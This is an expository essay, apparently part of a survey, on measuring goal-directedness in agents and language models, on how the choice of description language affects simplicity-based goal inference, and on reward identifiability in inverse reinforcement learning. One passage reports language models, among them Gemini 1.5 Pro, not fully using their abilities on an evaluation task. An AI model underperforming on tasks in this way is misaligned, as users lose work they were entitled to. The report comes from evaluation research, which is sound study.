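### Tests on language models

MEG is hard to apply to chatbots. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would tell us little, since the text is the model's own action. Researchers have therefore looked for tasks with outcomes outside the text.

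Xu and Rivera fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B on math problems, taking the training signal from either one random token in each text or every token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could still tell these versions apart on a different set of math problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between. But a sparse training signal is only loosely analogous to a sparse reward, and neither amounts to a simple goal. Xu and Rivera also acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning procedure.

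Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address a different problem, which is that a low score may mean that an agent lacks ability. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full use of its abilities − random performance).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The model first estimates the height of a single block. The researchers then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it thinks are tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's 17 cm and the model's 16 cm. GD is then 0.5, because the model achieves half of the simulated builder's gain over random towers. The simulated builder is the standard because nobody could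 reliably build the tallest tower from such measurements.

In spring 2025 tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured blocks less often when the measurements were part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models ranked similarly across tasks in how fully they used their abilities, which suggests that this is a stable property of each model.

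Because the goal comes from the prompt, this method doesn't need a stand-in for simplicity, but it also can't find a goal that a model acquired in training. Everitt and colleagues mention that training to keep answers short could compete with careful measurement.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It saw the whole grid and chose one step at a time. All its moves were optimal on open grids, but only 66.6% were optimal in mazes without loops.

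In such a maze only one direction is best at each step. If the code spreads errors evenly, the goal saves about 0.55 bits per move compared with a baseline of four equally likely directions. But most squares in a corridor have only two open directions. If the baseline excludes walls and the model's errors are all steps backward, the saving falls to about 0.08 bits per move.

Arghal and colleagues also placed a useless key in some grids. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. Keys usually mean progress in games, and they suspect that the model learned this association in training. An observer could add a clause about the key to the description, which would save about 0.5 bits per error if one of the three wrong directions leads to the key. The model erred on only 2.8% of its moves, so a 12-bit clause would need about 800 moves to shorten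 the description. As with the robot that goes around black floor, the clause could describe either a desire or a bias.

Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's errors were consistent with its internal representation of the grid. They trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal activations, to reconstruct the grid as the model represents it. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid and not from the lack of a goal.

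The evidence for this is mixed. The real grid still predicts the moves better on average (about 87%), so replacing it with the reconstructed one would lengthen the description. In mazes, the reconstructed grid explained only 37.4% of the wrong moves, while a map with the goal in a random place would explain about 25%. The reconstructed grid fits better than the real one when the researchers allow several candidate positions for the agent and the goal. But this gives each move more ways to count as optimal, and a fair comparison would add bits for that freedom.

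### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases are technical. If a mouse looks for cheese where there is none, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. The same is true if the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They worry that such agents count as pursuing the goal perfectly. But MEG is zero in both cases, as it is for any goal that makes all actions equally good. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so every behavior is equally goal-directed. This isn't a problem if we measure goal-directedness in bits saved, since such a goal saves none.

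Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might want the cheese now or be content to get it later. MEG gives the same score to all goals that predict the same moves. Adding the goal's length breaks the tie in favor of the shortest, and further tests, such as swapping the cheese for cream cheese, can show whether a longer goal improves prediction enough to justify its extra bits. But which of two goals is shorter depends on the language used to describe them, and no encoding removes the vagueness about what counts as cheese.

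MacDermott and colleagues also consider two mice that want the same cheese and watch each other. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. If one mouse's habits are fixed, an observer can treat it as part of the other's environment and calculate MEG as usual, but this doesn't work when both mice adapt. The researchers also concede that MEG may be intractable even for a single agent in a large environment.

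Rajcic and Søgaard argue against methods that look inside a system on the grounds that the same goal can have many implementations. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and tried to predict each network's task from its weights. Their classifiers did no better than chance, though they acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations may explain this. The experiment also used raw weights from separately trained networks, while Xu and Rivera used activations from versions of a single model. Methods that look only at behavior avoid the problem of multiple implementations, because networks trained on different tasks give different answers.

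MacDermott and colleagues would probably accept much of the conclusion, since they justify attributing goals by how useful this is for prediction. They say MEG measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a low score may only mean that the observer looked at the wrong variables. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

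### What to report

A score for a trained agent means little without the choices behind it, so a report should include:

- The baseline. Uniform guessing over the moves that are actually possible is the minimum, and a simple reactive rule is a much better test.
- The goal class, including the variables that a goal can depend on, how the researchers searched the class, and how many bits it takes to name a goal.
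- The noise model, with any fitted parameters and the reason for expecting the agent to err in that way.
- The sensitivity of the verdict to each of these choices. If a reasonable alternative changes which description is shorter, the report should say so and leave the question of the agent's goal open.

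## Whether the choice of language brings the observer back in

Even though comparing lengths was supposed to prevent it, the observer may still be choosing the goal by choosing the description language, the code or programming language in which they write the goals down. Which of the fitting goals is simplest depends on this language, and the robot's moves don't determine which language to use.

Even the universal prior has this problem, although its supporters call it objective and universal. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that it depends on the choice of a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and that different machines lead to different priors and predictions. How much this matters depends on how much two languages can disagree.

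### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves the invariance theorem in a few lines. He works with universal computers, each of which defines a description language, because its programs are descriptions of what it prints. Write K_U(s) for the length of the shortest program that makes computer U print s. U can imitate another computer V with the help of a prefix x if U, given x followed by any program, does what V does with the program alone. Write K_U(V) for the length of the shortest such prefix. The proof has three steps:

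1. Take the shortest program with which V prints s. It is K_V(s) bits long.
2. Put the prefix x in front of it and give the result to U. U does what V would do, so it prints s.
3. The combined program is K_U(V) + K_V(s) bits long, and U's shortest program for s can't be longer than that.

Therefore

K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + K_U(V).

Swapping U and V gives the limit in the other direction. In practice, the prefix is an interpreter, such as a LISP interpreter written in Python. Its length doesn't depend on s, so one invariance constant covers every object.

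An observer who compares goals cares about the gap between two lengths. Suppose that goal A is m bits shorter than goal B in V's language. In U's language, A can be longer than before by up to K_U(V) bits, and B can be shorter by up to K_V(U). A is therefore certain to remain the shorter goal in U's language only if

m > K_U(V) + K_V(U).

The theorem sets no upper limit on the length of either prefix. Müller shows this with a string s of a million random bits. An ordinary universal computer almost certainly has no short program for s. But we can build another universal computer that prints s when its program is the single digit 0, and runs any ordinary program that has a 1 in front of it. The probability of s is about 2^−1,000,000 on the ordinary computer and more than 1/2 on the rigged one. The shortest program for any other object is at most one bit longer on the rigged computer, so someone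 who checked it on a hundred other objects would notice almost no difference. Replacing s with the contrived utility function for some policy gives a language in which that function is the simplest goal.

A fixed constant matters little when the objects are very long, but Müller notes that work on artificial intelligence and physics often deals with short strings. Goals are short too. An interpreter for a real programming language can easily take thousands of bits, while the corner goal takes 15 bits.

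### Chargers and choors

A language less strange than the rigged computer can also change the result. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". A thing examined before a certain date is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds examined later are blue.

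We can do the same to the corner robot. Let a "choor" be the charger until the end of this year and the door from then on. Let a "darger" be the door until the end of this year and the charger from then on. In December, when the charger stood in the corner, the robot made the forty moves of the earlier example. A robot seeking the charger and a robot seeking the choor would have made the same moves, so the moves take 20 bits under either goal.

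In the charger language, the charger and the door each have a 4-bit name, and "reach the charger" takes 15 bits in total, as before. Describing a change of target takes 15 more bits, 4 for the new target and 11 for the instruction to switch on a particular date. "Reach the choor" therefore takes 30 bits, because it has to be written as "reach the charger, and from January 1 the door". In the choor language, the choor and the darger have the 4-bit names instead. "Reach the choor" then takes 15 bits, and "reach the charger" takes 30, because it has to be written as "reach the choor, and from January 1 the darger".

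| Hypothesis | Total bits in the charger language | Total bits in the choor language |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the charger | 35 | 50 |
| Reach the choor | 50 | 35 |
| No goal | 81 | 81 |

In the charger language, the charger is 2^15, or about 33,000, times as probable as the choor. In the choor language, the odds are reversed. The invariance theorem still holds, since no length changes by more than 15 bits. Both observers conclude that the robot has a goal and agree about where it was heading in December, but they disagree about where it will go in January.

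Each observer can object that the other's target is artificial and has a date built into it. In the choor language, a charger is a choor until December 31 and a darger afterward. Records of other robots don't help, because they also come from before January 1. The observers also disagree about what counts as a change of goal. Orseau and colleagues add bits whenever a system switches goals, and in the choor language, a robot that keeps going to the charger in January has switched from choors to dargers.

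### The search for a natural machine

An observer could avoid the dispute if some languages were natural regardless of anyone's taste. Müller tried to define this naturalness by how easily computers imitate each other. The rigged computer needs a one-bit prefix to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. If unnatural computers are generally hard to imitate, a computer's naturalness could be defined as the probability of arriving at it by chance.

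To make this precise, he defines a random walk that starts at any universal computer. After reading a random bit, that computer behaves like the computer it imitates when given that bit as a prefix. The walk moves to that second computer and repeats the step, skipping any bit that would lead to a computer that isn't universal. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each computer, whatever the starting point, these shares would be a natural prior over computers. Averaging over the computers with this prior would give every string a probability that didn't depend on any one machine.

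Müller proves that no such pattern exists. He constructs an endless series of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. The computer M_i reads the next i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary computer, and otherwise it turns into M_{i+1}. The chance of i zeros is 2^−i, which shrinks so fast that a walk starting at M₁ has a chance of at least

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289

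of continuing along the series forever. Because the walk can drift away like this, its long-run share of time at any particular computer is zero. He compares the series to a computer virus, since each computer mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

The walk does settle down on some smaller sets of computers, such as the set of computers that return to a fixed reference computer whenever a chosen word appears in the input. But someone has to choose the word and the reference computer. Müller also proves that if the method works for one set, it works for the set we get by renaming all the outputs, and each output keeps its probability under its new name. No set can therefore be uniquely natural.

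The choor language is a renaming of this kind. It swaps "charger" with "choor" and "door" with "darger" in the charger language, so the two languages have exactly the same structure and no formal test can give a reason to prefer either. Müller gives a physical example in which we want to write the state of a box of gas as a string. We can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and nothing about strings makes one order correct. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, and he argues for the general conclusion from the renaming problem. This is a strong argument against purely formal criteria, but it leaves open whether facts about chargers and doors, as opposed to strings, could give a reason to prefer one language.

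### Agents that depend on the machine

The choice of machine has larger effects on judgments about how capable an agent is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define an agent's intelligence as the average reward it earns across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Scores lie between 0 and 1. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure.

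*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that changing the prior can reverse this result. For any AIXI agent, one can define an environment that gives no reward forever after that agent's first action and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. For any small number δ, a prior that gives this environment a weight of 1 − δ and spreads the remaining δ as before is still universal. Under this prior, the AIXI agent scores at most δ, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 1 − δ. The paper also proves that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores within δ of the top score under some universal prior.

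In another construction, the machine reads m random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. An agent with this prior believes that its actions during those steps make no difference. If it cares only about those steps, every policy is optimal for it. An observer who is free to attribute these beliefs to a system can therefore explain any behavior with any goal.

The choice of language matters much less for prediction than for choosing actions. If someone uses the universal prior to predict a sequence that a program generates, the number of errors is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so a different machine changes this limit only by a constant. No such theorem exists for agents. An agent that starts out expecting disaster from some action never tries it, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the belief. The choice of language is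 therefore a smaller problem for an observer who compares goals only by how well they predict a robot's moves than for one who also rates how well the robot would do across many environments.

### Simplicity as an assumption

An observer could defend a language more easily if simple hypotheses were more likely to be true. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) examines an argument that they are. It starts from Solomonoff's prediction method, which uses the universal prior to favor whichever next symbol makes the whole sequence easier to compress. Solomonoff proved that this method is reliable, meaning that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities. According to the argument, a preference for simplicity is therefore reliable.

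Sterkenburg shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Each universal machine defines a predictor of Solomonoff's type, which is also a weighted average over all effective sources of data, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Any average that gives every source some weight is reliable if the true source is one of them. The reliability therefore comes from assuming that the source is effective, and the preference for short programs contributes nothing to it.

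Choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing the weights of the hypotheses. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that, if we measure errors in code length, a weighted average needs at most log2(1/w) more bits than a hypothesis with weight w, on every possible sequence. This guarantee holds for any positive weights, so the charger language and the choor language both have it. Each gives a tighter limit for the target it weights more heavily.

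A language for goals therefore reflects assumptions about which goals are likely. These assumptions can be good. People often build robots that seek chargers and rarely build robots that seek choors, and an observer who knows this has a reason to give chargers a short name. But that reason is a fact about what people build, and calling the charger "simple" gives the observer no further reason.

### Codes that fit any system

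The observer in the earlier examples looks for a short description of the agent's behavior. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth instead shows that maximizing a utility function is equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a suitable code.

To build the code, give each outcome x a length of

ℓ(x) = log2 Z − u(x), where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes.

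These lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality with equality because the weights 2^−ℓ(x) sum to 1. The average length of the outcome's description is log2 Z minus the average utility, so an agent that raises its average utility shortens the average description by the same amount. Suppose a robot can end up on any of nine tiles, and the charger's tile has a utility of 3 and the others 0. Then Z = 8 + 8 = 16, so the charger's tile takes 1 bit to describe and every other tile takes 4. The robot makes the description of its final position as short as possible by going to the charger.

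The construction also works in reverse, from a code to a utility function. If a stone has rolled into a ditch, an observer can write a code in which that spot in the ditch takes 1 bit. Under this code the stone has made the world easier to describe, so it has maximized a utility function. A commenter concluded that everything is an optimizer relative to some code, and that asking whether a system is an optimizer only makes sense once someone has chosen which codes to allow. Wentworth answers that most systems maximize only functions of what happens close to them, while a system that makes and carries out long-term plans has to maximize a function of things far away. This rules out many trivial cases, but an observer can still wait to see a system's distant effects and then give them short codewords. As with Grünwald's coin tosses, a code that someone writes after seeing the result is no evidence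 of a pattern.

The observer chooses more than the language. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* treats four conditions for agency as relative to a frame: having a boundary that separates the system from its surroundings, being the source of its own actions, having a goal, and adapting to what it observes. The boundary around a person feeling their way with a stick can include the stick or leave it out. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as pursuing the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock as pursuing the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need a further principle to rule out goals that seem meaningless, and the paper lists Occam's razor as one of several candidates. On this view, a preference for short descriptions is one of the observer's prior commitments, so it can't make a goal independent of the observer.

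Code length also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is only the corner robot's motors and wheels, its inputs are steering commands, and "turn as commanded" describes its behavior perfectly without a goal. If the system is the whole robot, its inputs come from the room, and the charger goal gives the shorter description.

The paper calls these choices arbitrary, but it shows only that several frames are possible, not that they are all equally good. It also gives no formal proof and leaves open how to choose a frame. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but physics has exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. For description languages, the invariance theorem only limits how much description lengths can change from one language to another.

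### Ways of fixing the language

The simplest reply to the objection is to fix one language before looking at any system. This rules out codes invented to suit the result, and the correction for searching through many goals requires nothing more. But the choor language also meets this requirement if its user chose it before December. Two honest observers can each fix a language in advance and still expect the robot to go to different places in January.

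*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing an encoding. A universal machine only simulates other machines, so two that encode those machines in the same way always produce the same outputs. This makes the choice of a language somewhat easier to discuss, because it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is.

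Another possible requirement is that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can imitate each other with short prefixes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* calculates the prefixes for a machine with a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow a fixed policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above δ. That machine can imitate the ordinary one with a prefix of about log2(1/δ) bits, or 10 bits if δ is 1/1,000. For the ordinary machine to imitate it, the prefix has to describe the policy, δ and the ordinary machine. A policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description, so the requirement does little to exclude this machine. The paper also notes that the requirement only moves the problem to choosing which machine counts as ordinary.

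#### Physics, human concepts and trained models

A language based on physics breaks the tie between chargers and choors. A camera can recognize a charger on any day, but recognizing a choor also requires a calendar. If the length of a target's name reflects the equipment needed to detect it, the charger has the shorter name. This reply assumes that the physical world makes some properties more basic than others, an idea that the philosopher David Lewis defended in the theory of meaning.

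Ordinary goals have long descriptions in the language of physics. A charger is a complicated arrangement of metal and plastic, while the corner is just a pair of coordinates, so "go to these coordinates" would be shorter than "reach the charger". The observer would then expect the robot to keep visiting the corner after someone moved the charger. The observer also still has to decide how to encode physical states, as Müller's box of gas shows.

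A language of human concepts gives short names to chargers, doors and cheese. It suits Dennett's aim of helping people predict what a system will do, and it excludes choors because nobody uses the word. But it makes the result depend on which concepts people have. If a machine sought a chemical mixture that no human language has a word for, its goal would take many bits to state even if the machine were simple. A similar goal that people do have a word for, plus a few extra deviations, could then give the shorter description.

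An observer could take the lengths from a trained language model instead of compiling such a language by hand. The model assigns each word in a sentence stating the goal a probability p based on the words before it, and the sentence's length is the sum of log2(1/p) over its words. Anyone with the same model can check the length, and the observer can't adjust it for a particular robot. Most models would presumably give "reach the charger" a much shorter code than "reach the charger, and from January 1 the door", since people seldom write about goals that change on a set date.

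However, these lengths measure how often people write about a goal, so a familiar goal would get a shorter length than an equally simple one that few people have discussed. Two phrasings of the same goal would also have different lengths, so the observer would have to add up the probabilities of all the phrasings or pick one. The observer also still chooses the model, and another model would give different lengths.

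#### Families of languages and large margins

An observer can name a family of languages instead of defending one, and accept a conclusion only if it holds in all of them. Suppose the family contains every language that can imitate a reference language, and be imitated by it, using a prefix of at most c bits in each direction. Then, by the condition derived from the invariance theorem, a conclusion that holds by more than 2c bits in the reference language holds in every language in the family.

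With the charger language as the reference, the charger goal beats no goal by 46 bits, so that conclusion is safe for any c up to 22. The charger goal beats the choor goal by 15 bits, which is safe only for c up to 7. The choor language makes the charger goal 15 bits longer, so it needs a prefix of at least 15 bits to imitate the charger language. A family of languages with c = 7 therefore excludes it, and a family that includes it can't be used to decide between the two targets.

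Comparing goals across a family of description languages separates the conclusions that depend on the language from those that don't, but the observer still chooses which languages to include. Including only one is the same as choosing a language. If the family includes every universal language, it supports no conclusions, because for any goal some language in it describes that goal in one bit.

When the margin in description length is large, the observer can specify the family of languages less precisely. Consider an agent whose policy takes 100,000 bits to describe and whose goal takes 500. If the prefixes are at most 1,000 bits long, the contrived utility function takes at least about 99,000 bits in every language of the family, and the goal takes at most 1,500. A language in which the contrived function was short would have to contain nearly the whole policy. In the discussion of Wentworth's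 work, one commenter argued that a goal spelling out an entire history of the universe would be too long for any language a physical system could use to make it short. Another replied that two languages can have fairly short prefixes and still lead to extremely different priors.

The choice of language matters for some goals and not for others. Large margins rule out the contrived function for any complicated agent, but they don't help with a thermostat, whose contrived function takes only a few bits more than its sensible goal. They also don't help when the observer has to infer the planner together with the goal, because in every c-reasonable language the degenerate pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe are within c bits of the simplest pair. If two goals predict the same moves, as the charger and the choor do in December, the margin between them is only the difference in length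 between their names.

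## Whether more evidence makes the prior irrelevant

The observers' disagreement about chargers and choors will eventually end, because in January the charger and the choor are in different places and the robot's moves show which one it is heading for. Suppose it keeps going to the charger, and both observers expect errors on 10% of moves, spread evenly over the three wrong directions. When the two targets lie in different directions, a move toward the charger is 27 times as probable under the charger goal as under the choor goal, which is about 4.75 bits of evidence for the charger. The observer who uses the choor language starts January with 15 bits in favor of the choor and comes to favor the charger on the fourth such move.

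Many Bayesians hope that forecasters' predictions always grow closer with more information. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, traces this idea back at least to Bruno de Finetti in 1937 and writes that it became popular because it makes subjective probabilities somewhat objective. If judgments about a system's goal grew closer in the same way, the choice of language would matter only while the record was short.

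### Why predictions converge

Let M be an observer's forecast, a weighted average over all the hypotheses the observer admits, and let H be one of them, with weight w. The average includes w × H, so M(D) ≥ w × H(D) for any record D. In bits,

log2(1/M(D)) ≤ log2(1/H(D)) + log2(1/w).

The guarantee that Sterkenburg describes for any positive weights limits the total number of extra bits, so the average loss per move shrinks as the record grows. The charger goal takes 30 bits in the choor language, so the loss is at most 0.01 bits per move over 3,000 moves. Orseau and colleagues conclude from this bound that the observer's prior bias quickly vanishes with evidence.

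More moves toward the charger never rule out every rival goal. There is always another that switches at a later date, such as the charger until the end of next year and the door from then on, and the moves so far are no evidence against it. But the prior weights of all these goals sum to at most 1, so the total weight of those whose dates are still to come shrinks toward zero as time passes, while the charger's weight stays the same.

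In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result, about forecasts of the entire future. *Merging and testing opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) states it for two forecasters, P and Q, who see the same record. If Q rules out every event that P rules out, then Q is certain that the largest difference between their forecasts for any event will shrink to zero as observations accumulate. This condition is called absolute continuity, and *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) explains it as agreement about which events are possible. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* adds that if the condition holds in both directions, both forecasters expect to agree.

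Any prior that gives the true hypothesis some positive weight meets the condition, because M is then at least w × H. But it fails easily. If one observer is certain that the robot errs on exactly 10% of moves and another is certain of 20%, each rules out the long-run error rate that the other expects, and their forecasts never merge. Pomatto and colleagues prove that the condition is essentially necessary. They also show that two people can satisfy Leonard Savage's axioms for rational belief, agree about what is possible and still disagree forever. This can happen because the axioms allow some unusual probabilities that the theorem doesn't cover.

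The theorem can also be weaker than it seems. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) says that the Bayesian reading of the theorem describes only what one forecaster believes will happen to the two forecasts. Pomatto and colleagues give another reading, in which Q is the process that produces the data. P's forecasts then become accurate, but only if P gives nonzero probability to every event that has nonzero probability under Q.

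### How long the prior lasts

The log odds between two goals equal the difference in their description lengths plus the difference in how well they have predicted the system's moves so far. If one goal takes 30 more bits to state than its rival but saves an average of 0.25 bits per step in encoding those moves, it makes up for its extra length after about 120 steps.

| Steps | Bits saved | Odds |
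|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A billion to one for the shorter goal |
| 40 | 10 | A million to one for the shorter goal |
| 80 | 20 | A thousand to one for the shorter goal |
| 120 | 30 | Even |
| 160 | 40 | A thousand to one for the longer goal |

The longer goal overtakes the shorter one after 120 steps. In general, the number of steps this takes is about the difference in length divided by the bits the longer goal saves per step, so a prior that favored the shorter goal by 10 more bits would delay the change by 40 steps.

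The saving comes only from steps on which the goals make different predictions. If the robot pursues the longer goal with a 10% error rate, that goal saves about 4.1 bits, on average, at each step where the two goals favor different directions. An average of 0.25 bits per step therefore means that they differ on about one step in 16. An experimenter who could make them differ on every step would need about eight steps instead of 120. When an observer considers a small, fixed set of goals, such as the four balloons in the grid world, the number of steps needed depends mostly on how soon the paths to them separate.

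If the prior odds against a goal are a billion to one and it predicts only as well as its rival, the odds are still a billion to one after a million steps. The prior can also decide the outcome when a goal predicts better for a while and then stops. The clause about black floor saved 31.6 bits over six detours. If someone paints over the strip after the sixth detour, the clause saves no more bits, and an observer whose language needs 40 bits to state it will never accept it.

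### Goals that predict the same behavior

Merging of opinions concerns only predictions. Two observers can give every future move the same probability while one thinks the robot wants the charger and the other thinks it wants something else. The record of its moves can't change the odds between goals that predict the same moves, so each observer keeps the odds they started with.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's test. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R, which gives a number to each state, exactly when

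(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^−1 R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_π is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the policy, P_a is the same table for always taking action a, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)^−1 R is the long-run value of each state. The condition therefore means that no action leads, on average, to states of higher value than the policy's action does. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, so no experiment can rule it out.

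Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity. Some rewards differ only in scale or by a constant, and they treat these as the same reward in different units. Other rewards lead to the same behavior in the environment where the observer watched the agent, but not in every environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y and pass through y whenever that doesn't make the path longer. Moving the walls shows that the agent also values y, and a further maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four.

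An experimenter with complete control over the environment needs few experiments. Amin and Singh's procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, to find the best and worst states. Then, in every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 100 states, finding the best state takes about 7 environments, finding the worst takes another 7, and estimating all the other values to within a hundredth takes 7 more. An experimenter who can only add walls has much less control. In Amin and Singh's tests on 10 by 10 mazes, where the largest reward was 10, estimates from the best single maze were off by more than 5 on some square. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible was effective.

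Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents with the soft form of Boltzmann noise. As before, the errors of such agents reveal more than perfect play would. Even so, for any policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function makes π the agent's policy and v the long-run value of each state:

f(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

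T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In a room with 40 tiles and four directions, the reward consists of 160 numbers. The policy determines 120 of them, because the probabilities on each tile sum to 1, and the other 40, the values v, are free. The reward adds v(s) when the robot leaves a tile and subtracts the discounted v(s′) when it enters the next. These terms cancel along any path, so their total depends only on where the robot started. Changing a reward in this way is called potential shaping.

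Setting v to zero leaves f = (1/β) log π(a|s), which rewards the robot for doing whatever it tends to do. This is the contrived utility function again, in a form suited to noisy agents. Watching the robot in one room can never distinguish this reward from the charger goal, but watching it in a second room with different walls can. Under this reward, every tile has a long-run value of zero wherever the walls are, so the robot should move from each tile with the same probabilities as in the first room. If it takes a new route instead, the contrived reward is wrong.

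Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior in two environments, or from two agents with the same reward and different discount factors, is typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The actions must have sufficiently varied effects. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated behavior can become large errors in the reward. The proof also assumes that the same reward applies in both environments, so it doesn't rule out a contrived function that lists the right moves for each one.

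#### Using the inferred goal somewhere else

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) lets the reward depend on where a move leads, as well as on the state and the action. This adds another ambiguity. Suppose that on a wet patch, a move east takes the robot to the charger 90% of the time and slides it into the door the other 10%. A reward of 1 for reaching the charger and a reward of 9 for hitting the door both average 0.9, so the robot behaves the same under either. If someone dries the floor and the move always succeeds, it is worth 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose outcomes differ between two environments, a reward that fits perfectly in one can imply any value in the other.

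This doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues, who observe the agent in both environments and consider only rewards for states and actions. In practice, an observer would expect the robot to want the charger, because "one point for reaching the charger" is a shorter goal than "nine points for sliding from the wet patch into the door". That expectation is probably right, but it comes entirely from the prior. If the floor stays wet, the prior will matter as much on the thousandth day as on the first.

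Evidence other than behavior can help. Skalse and colleagues also consider judges who compare pairs of short runs and make more mistakes when the two runs are close in value. With enough comparisons, the rates of these mistakes determine the reward of every possible move. If the judges never made mistakes, their comparisons would reveal only how the runs rank.

Results from 2025 and 2026 describe the ambiguity more precisely but do not remove it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms that potential shaping remains possible "regardless of how rich the data is". If the reward depends only on the state, the data determine it up to a constant in some environments, depending on how actions move the agent between states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards can also differ on moves the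 agent has no chance of making.

Other researchers choose one reward from the set. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalizing convention, and one of its representative rewards is the logarithm of the policy, the same contrived function as above. This reward is a convenient label for the whole set and is not meant to describe what the agent wants. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prefers sparse rewards or rewards with a simple matrix structure. This preference is a simplicity prior, and more observations of the same policy will never correct it.

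An observer can also look for a reward that is useful without being exact. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that a single fixed pair of strategies can leave a player's exact reward undetermined, and instead looks for a reward under which that player would respond to opponents in approximately the same way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof that if an agent is observed in sufficiently varied environments, the inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even if it isn't fully determined.

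All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. Without that knowledge, Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs can fit the agent's behavior in every environment.

### Agents and devices in universal classes

The prior can also last forever in the comparison between agents and devices, if the observer admits every computable device and every computable goal and gives each a weight of 2 to the minus its length. A contrived goal can then copy any device with a bits of extra code, and a device can contain any goal and its planner with b extra bits. For the two weighted averages, this means that M_g ≥ 2^−a × M_d and M_d ≥ 2^−b × M_g. Together these give

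2^−a ≤ M_g / M_d ≤ 2^b.

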